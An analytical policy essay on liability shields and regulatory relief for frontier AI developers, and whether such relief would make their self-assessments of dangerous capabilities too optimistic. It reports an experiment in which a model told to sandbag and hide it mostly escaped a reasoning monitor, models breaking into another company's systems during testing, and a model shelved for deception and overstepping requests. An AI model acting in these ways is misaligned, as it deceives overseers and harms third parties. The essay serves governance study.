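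The other way is to accept the safety requirements in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission approved under the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits developers of the riskiest models to write a safety framework, test their models against it and report to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are compulsory whether or not a developer signs.

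A signatory can use the code to show that it meets those duties, whereas other developers have to show this by some other adequate means. The Commission has said it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act allows the Commission to impose them from August 2026. The Commission can still fine a signatory, and signing gives no protection from private lawsuits. The main benefit of signing is probably a clearer idea of what the regulator expects.

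### Relief for finding little new risk

Some of these rules also reduce a developer's duties when the developer finds that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. Under the EU code, a signatory must normally use independent outside evaluators, but it can skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already shown to be safe. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant short tests of dangerous ability, and the developer must not know of any differences or foresee any new ways of causing harm that would raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison itself and justifies it in its report to the AI Office.

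SB 3444 has a broader exception. A developer would keep itsful​l liability protection without publishing a protocol or test report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. Because the judgement must be reasonable, a court could question it, but only after a critical harm had occurred.

The FRONTIER Act offers a much weaker form of relief. An outside assessor would decide how often to report on a developer, based on how severe its risks were and how fast they were changing. A developer with low risks could expect fewer reports, but at least one every six months. This is the only one of the three in which someone other than the developer makes the initial finding.

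### Federal proposals of 2026

Most of this year's federal proposals would give relief to all developers unconditionally. In March the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, describes the recommendation and the difficulty of separating a user's misconduct from a flaw in the model's design, but mentions no requirement to have a safety framework. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would block certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

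The same two members sponsored the FRONTIER Act. It would make a framework compulsory for any frontier developer that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also need a federally licensed assessor to judge whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Rewarding adoption would have little purpose, because developers above these thresholds would have no choice. The US similarly made its advanced approach compulsory for the largest banks.

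The act would still benefit developers in two ways. States could not impose their own rules on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. To restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, the federal government would have to follow a procedure in the act, and its orders would expire after 45 or 90 days unless officials made new findings. A developer would get both benefits even if its assessor had found its safeguards inadequate.

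The act would give the assessors immunity from lawsuits. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only over death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Developers could still be sued under general state law, for example for negligence. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

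Later drafts combined similar elements. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A developer whose evaluator found no such risk would presumably be less likely to have its model blocked, but the reported terms do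 not give it immunity.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft from some Democrats that would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

### The offers by condition

The table sorts the offers by what a developer must do to earn the relief. It leaves out the federal proposals that would benefit every developer.

| Condition | Offer | Relief | Who judges the condition | Status |
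|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Illinois SB 3444 | No liability for critical harm, unless intentional or reckless | A court, after the harm | Sent back to committee in May 2026 |
| Publication | RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | A court, after the harm | Not passed |
| Private certification | California SB 813, 2025 versions | Immunity, later a presumption of reasonable care | A private body chosen by the state | Passed in 2026 without the protection |
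| Private certification | Ohio HB 628 | Presumption against liability | A private body licensed by the state | Introduced in the 2025–26 session |
| Signing an officially approved code | EU code | Easier proof of compliance and possibly lower fines | The European Commission | In operation |
| Low-risk finding | EU code | No outside evaluation of the new model | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | In operation |
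| Low-risk finding | Illinois SB 3444 | Protection without new documents | The developer, then a court | As above |

None of the three state laws written for frontier developers gives them relief for having an approved safety framework. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and implement a safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 will require the same from 1 January 2027, and a yearly outside audit from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the attorneys general can enforce the three laws, so private citizens cannot sue under them. This restriction applies only to the new duties, and a victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

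Some broader AI laws reward good practice. In Texas, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework. But that law concerns prohibited uses such as deliberate discrimination, and no official approves the company's framework. Among the rules for frontier models, the EU code currently comes closest to offering a reward, in return for a promise to follow a common standard.

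### What the relief could be worth

There seems to be no published estimate of what any of this relief is worth to a developer, and nothing like the impact studies that projected banks' savings under Basel II. For a liability shield, the calculation would be:

```
yearly value = yearly chance of a covered disaster
               × damages the developer would otherwise expect to pay
```

Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster with $1 billion in damages, the minimum for property damage under SB 3444. If victims would have an even chance of winning without the liability shield, the shield is worth $500,000 a year to the developer. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 and the damages are $20 billion, it is worth $100 million a year. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, because no such disaster has happened. A company cannot pay out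 more than it owns, so shielding it from damages above that amount reduces victims' claims on paper but saves shareholders nothing. That extra protection could still lower the developer's insurance costs or reassure its investors.

The value of avoiding delay is easier to estimate. A developer that just reaches the FRONTIER Act's highest tier has revenue of about $140 million a month. If a new model brings in half of that, a finding that the model is below a capability threshold is worth up to $70 million in revenue if it avoids a one-month delay, and up to about $210 million if it avoids a 90-day federal order. The true gain is smaller, since the developer has costs and some customers would wait. Still, the finding could be worth more to such a developer than the legal shield for adopting a framework, because at the lower of the two estimates for the shield, a one-month delay costs far more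 than the shield saves in a year.

The value of the EU's relief is unknown because the Commission may never impose a fine and the Act sets no fixed discount for signatories. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. The value of overriding state laws is also unknown. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois duties as closely aligned with those in California and New York, apart from the audit. Replacing three similar sets of rules with one might save a large developer little for now, though it would protect the developer from stricter state laws later.

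## Would such relief make AI developers' self-assessments too optimistic?

Nobody knows yet, because no frontier developer has received legal protection for adopting a safety framework, and the EU's easier treatment of developers that sign its code is too new and too vague to study. Behn and colleagues could compare a German bank's estimates under two sets of rules, but nobody can make that comparison for AI models. Researchers can look at how developers assess themselves now, when a finding of low risk already spares them delay and the cost of safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic ruled out that a model had crossed one threshold on weak evidence, though its conclusion was probably right, and OpenAI twice delayed products because of what its tests found. Relief would add to the existing pressure towards optimism mainly if it depended on a finding of low risk, or if it protected a developer from liability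 for a wrong one.

### Where optimism can enter

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be, and a developer that wants a finding below the threshold can settle each doubt in its own favour.

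A developer can also run tests that understate the model's ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of its attempts. The reported success rate will be 20% if the developer allows one attempt, but 93% if it allows twelve and counts any success, assuming the attempts are independent. If the threshold is 50%, the first result falls below it and the second above. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found one developer reporting the twelve-attempt figure for hacking challenges but often the one-attempt figure for tests of self-improvement. Two developers had tested versions of their models without the usual safety training, but neither reported training a model specifically for the dangerous tasks, which might have raised its scores.

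If the model does reach a threshold, the developer must judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and it can be too optimistic about that as well. Finally, the developer can write a framework with high thresholds and vague promises, which is easy to meet even if every test result is correct.

### What each condition would favour

Relief for adopting a framework gives developers an incentive to choose an undemanding one, because a strict framework earns no more relief than a weak one that qualifies. Developers also have good reasons, apart from the relief, to want room for judgement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the industry prefers flexible frameworks that leave decisions to each company. It also found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice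 became law.

OpenAI already has a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI 2026). Published in May 2026, it explains how OpenAI's practices fit the California and EU rules, while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law. According to the new framework, the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the legal one depends on the laws' computing thresholds. There is nothing improper about this, and OpenAI keeps the more ambitious document without any legal reward. But if relief depended on keeping the promises in the legal framework, OpenAI would have a reason to put the promises it was more likely to break in the Preparedness Framework.

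Giving developers regulatory relief for a low risk estimate encourages them to find low risk. The EU code's exemption from outside evaluation does this mildly, by giving developers a reason to conclude that a new model is similar to an older, safe one.

Liability relief blurs the distinction, because it can make a low finding more attractive even when the developer gets the relief whatever it finds. Suppose a low finding would save a developer $70 million by avoiding a one-month delay, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the finding is wrong, and that releasing the model without stronger safeguards raises the yearly chance of a disaster with $20 billion in damages by one percentage point. If victims have an even chance of winning and the company can afford the damages, its expected liability is $100 million a year, which gives it a financial reason to get the finding right. A liability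 shield would remove that expected cost while the developer kept the $70 million saving. The American bills would keep liability for recklessness, which might preserve some of the deterrent, but reading an ambiguous test optimistically is seldom reckless.

### Why developers might behave like the banks

A developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does, because it controls access before release and has the version without safeguards and the full record of training. Even so, its knowledge can be poor. During a hacking test in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. Favourable judgements are easiest to make when the evidence is uncertain, and a developer that can miss an event like that will often have to work with uncertain evidence.

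Developers also have more choice of method than the banks had. Banks agreed on what a default was and could count them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control, self-improvement or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Developers also have to replace their tests often, because new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. OpenAI had three tests for the threshold at which a model could help an expert create a new biological threat. With its GPT-6 Astra model, it retired two of them and added three new ones. It published the retired tests' results one last time, which helps outsiders check the change. Still, a developer that picks new tests each year has many chances to favour tests that its model fails, which make the model look safer.

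*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises developers for not explaining why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety. For example, OpenAI once wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, without saying what result would have changed its conclusion. If a developer does not commit to such a threshold in advance, it is hard to show afterwards that it chose a lenient one.

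Safeguards are expensive too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for its new monitoring system at roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitors. At that rate, a developer that spends $500 million a year running models with tool access would spend another $100 million monitoring them.

Errors in AI developers' self-assessments may stay hidden for longer than errors in banks' ratings did. German companies defaulted often enough for researchers to find the bias in those ratings within five years. But if a developer's mistaken assessment creates a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year, there is still a 95% chance that no disaster will happen in five years. The assessment would then appear correct, and the developer could come to believe that it was.

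An AI model, unlike a loan, may also perform badly on purpose. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it underperformed in real tests. But a developer that profits from a low score has less reason to look hard for deliberate underperformance.

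### Why the pull might be weaker

A bank could save capital with every small cut in a loan's estimated probability of default (PD), and it had thousands of loans. An AI developer gains only if its assessment puts a model below a threshold, and no plausible choice of test will do that for a model far above it. The incentive to be optimistic is therefore strong only for models near a threshold, and a developer assesses only a few of those a year. But each of these assessments is worth much more than the estimate for a single loan, and senior managers are likely to be involved.

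Developers also want to advertise what their models can do. Before it released Astra, OpenAI called it state-of-the-art in areas including cybersecurity and science, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). A company that sells a model to security teams because it is good at finding software flaws would find it hard to tell a regulator that the model is bad at finding them. Banks had no similar reason to boast about their riskiest borrowers. Advertising makes it harder for developers to understate skills that customers want, such as hacking and research, but not skills that few honest customers will pay for, such as making a pathogen more dangerous.

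A developer also bears part of the risk of a wrong finding, because it uses its own models before anyone else does. If it underestimates a model's hacking ability, its research computers are the first systems at risk. Basel II's use test relied on the similar idea that a bank would lose money on its loans if it believed its own false estimates.

The other deterrents are legal and social. Developers can still be liable for negligence, and California law requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Most of the rules that CSIS compared protect employees who report problems, although New York's law does not. Staff can discourage optimistic assessments because they see the results before anyone can make them look better, and AI researchers can usually find another job. Concern for reputation may encourage either caution or optimism. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety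 standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may dislike a delayed model as much as a scandal. In August OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies made these opposite choices under similar commercial pressure. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was.

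### How Anthropic ruled out a threshold

The most detailed outside account of a developer's judgement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work without supervision. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic needed to know whether the model could automate AI research, which would have called for stronger safeguards. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

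Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of them had never answered the question directly. METR classed this as a significant problem in its original review but dropped it from the updated one, *METR's Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

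Contacting only the people with worrying answers biases a survey even if nobody pressures them. Some employees who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them to reconsider. A bank makes the same mistake if it rechecks only the high risk estimates that raise its capital requirements. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

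The questions were a bigger problem because the lowest answer available was a chance below 50%. The results would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%, though a 40% chance of reaching a dangerous threshold is not low. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether it could rule out the threshold, and METR thought this might have encouraged reassuring answers.

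METR also questioned the threshold itself. A model might do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. That could speed up AI development enormously without fully automating it. Anthropic could then truthfully report that its model was below the threshold and still miss much of the danger.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from this model automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's published evidence. The survey was a weak method, though its answer seems to have been right. Nothing shows that Anthropic designed it to get a low finding, but the flaws that might have affected the answers would all have made one more likely. The same method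 could easily give a wrong answer for a model closer to the threshold. Anthropic itself expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

### OpenAI's adverse findings

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It had never placed a model at that level before. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach the threshold. The system card, published with the model two days later, gives findings in three areas. (In OpenAI's framework, High is the level below Critical and also requires safeguards.)

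| Area | Finding for GPT-6 Astra | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system |
| Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution, but not Critical | Passed OpenAI's guide value on three of four tests for High and on none of four for Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Fixed 78% of 41 real research bugs, which was below the guide value |

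The cyber finding led to substantial restrictions and delays at OpenAI. The company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, kept many research projects on hold until they met new security rules, and limited customers' access to the model's most advanced hacking skills. It had also stopped some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so the finding did not cause all of this. A company spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

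That incident makes Astra weaker evidence of honest self-assessment. OpenAI made its finding just after its models had broken into another company's systems, when people would not have believed a claim of modest hacking ability. A developer might be less strict with itself when no such incident has just happened.

The finding also did not delay the release for long. Less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI's leaders decided, on the advice of an internal safety group, that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied partly on a test that deliberately gave models the chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed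 failures did not show the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI itself judged both whether the model was dangerous and whether the company could contain the danger, and the second judgement had become the important one.

OpenAI then went further, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception, had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them, and "didn't quite meet the bar". The company's own researchers had raised the concerns during testing, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

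This is the best evidence against the simple prediction that developers will always reach the profitable conclusion. OpenAI had a finished product and a launch date, and no regulator had ordered it to stop. But the cost was limited, since OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the public might not otherwise have learned the reason. The public does not hear about adverse results that a developer plays down. Two strict decisions at one company prove that such decisions are possible, but we cannot infer from them how often developers are too lenient.

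### When outsiders tested the same model

The American shared-loan tests worked because several banks rated the same borrower. The nearest equivalent in AI is an outside evaluator testing a model that its developer has also tested. In METR's review, the outside evaluator thought the developer's evidence was too weak, but with Astra the developer reached the more worrying result.

Irregular, a security company, ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see one after giving Astra a lot of time and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra broke a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the normal protections. Astra broke the official release after another 12 hours. If OpenAI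 had wanted to rate Astra below the Critical threshold, it could have used Irregular's result as a respectable excuse.

The difference probably reflects how hard each team worked to draw out the model's abilities. Developers know how to get the best performance from their own systems and have the resources to run them for days. An outside evaluator is more independent but may find less. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tested Astra, reported that limited time had made its analysis less thorough and that it had not finished testing whether the model could evade monitoring while carrying out tasks.

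### Frameworks that became looser or stricter

Developers have both tightened and loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change and to keep the overall risk from rising much. The next month Anthropic narrowed the security part of its third safeguard level, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released the first model under that level. Anthropic may have decided that the old standard was unrealistic, but the timing is also what one would expect if it narrowed the standard because complying was about to become expensive.

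In 2026, by contrast, after an embarrassing incident, OpenAI required more evidence of good behaviour throughout training and announced that it would extend the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI had written the 2025 option with competitors in mind. Neither change involved a liability shield or a lighter rule, so frameworks already respond to events and competition without such relief.

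### How much would relief add?

For the developer discussed earlier, avoiding a one-month delay is worth up to $70 million. The previous section valued a liability shield at $500,000 to $100 million a year. If every developer with a framework got the shield, a low finding would still be worth $70 million in avoided delay, and the shield would mainly make mistakes cost less. If only developers with models below a threshold got it, a low finding would be worth between $70.5 million and $170 million in the first year. Relief might therefore add almost nothing to the commercial pressure for a low finding, or more than double it.

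If developers' findings looked too optimistic after relief began, relief would not necessarily be the cause, because developers already have a $70 million incentive to be optimistic. A better test would copy the German study. If a shield covered harm from weapons but not from financial fraud, a researcher could compare the same developer's judgements in both areas with those of an outside evaluator, before and after the shield took effect. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they change their tests with almost every model, so even a large effect might be hard to detect.

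### Terms that would weaken the pull

A developer gains little from rating a model's risk as low if it must apply the same safeguards anyway. OpenAI moved in this direction voluntarily in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could pose a High risk in cybersecurity (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). Such a rule removes the incentive to rate risk low only at the level where it applies. A developer that treats every model as High risk still gains by finding that a model falls short of Critical.

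The drawback is that weak models carry safeguards they don't need. At OpenAI's rate of about 20%, monitoring $200 million worth of computing a year on harmless models would waste $40 million. Safeguards can also get in customers' way. OpenAI expected Astra's to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. And a developer that made a model safer, for example by keeping dangerous material out of its training, would get no lighter treatment. Capital floors can likewise make banks hold more capital than safe loans need.

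**Common tests.** If every developer had to use the same tests, with the same number of attempts and the same tools, none could get a lower result by choosing an easier method. Regulators could also compare developers. Developers have shown that they will take part in a common process. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR ran a second exercise from August to October. *METR's How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a shared method covering a model's alignment, the developer's control over it and how far AI is speeding up research. OpenAI has also promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards.

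Common tests go out of date quickly, though. Astra got a perfect score on a public hacking benchmark, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because it had seen old software flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. Developers can also learn from a fixed test what to train for, or what to train the model to avoid, so regulators would have to keep paying for new, secret tests. Khan points out another problem with OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would develop the methods together with the companies it will measure. The companies have most of the expertise, so leaving them out would make the tests worse, but including them gives them a chance to make the tests easier.

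An evaluator that wants a developer to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. METR reviewed Anthropic's report under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't do so and removed nothing, but METR wants to end such vetoes. Instead of letting developers choose their evaluators, a regulator could assign them and pay them from a fee on all developers. The evaluators would need to test the model itself, because the annual audits in OpenAI's proposal would mainly check whether a developer had followed its own framework, even if that framework was weak.

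CSIS records that the California and New York bills both required outside evaluators at some point, but neither law does, although Illinois did adopt such a requirement. Outside evaluation would cause delays for developers and require them to show their most valuable secrets to more people. Evaluators might also miss abilities that the developer would have found, as Irregular seems to have done, so their tests should supplement the developer's rather than replace them. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The government would still need enough staff to keep up with every release. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if the government missed a deadline, so an understaffed evaluator would hardly limit developers.

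A developer that misreports its findings could lose its legal protection, but this penalty is weak by itself. Suppose regulators have a 10% chance of discovering a misstatement, and the developer would then lose protection worth $100 million a year for five years. The expected cost is $50 million, less than the $70 million the developer saves by avoiding a month's delay. If the protection is worth only $500,000 a year, the expected cost is $250,000. Regulators would need to add fines, or raise the chance of discovery through outside tests and whistleblower protections.

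They would also have to define a misstatement. If developers lost relief whenever a finding turned out to be wrong, they would lose it after most disasters, which is when they need it. Few would then go to much trouble to get it. If only deliberate lies counted, the rule wouldn't cover lenient choices like a survey with no answer below 50%, and developers would be safer not running tests that might give bad news. A workable middle course is to withdraw relief when a developer leaves out a required test or hides a result, whatever it believed. That calls for a list of required tests, and the developer would have to keep a full record of every run, including the failures, for somebody else to read.
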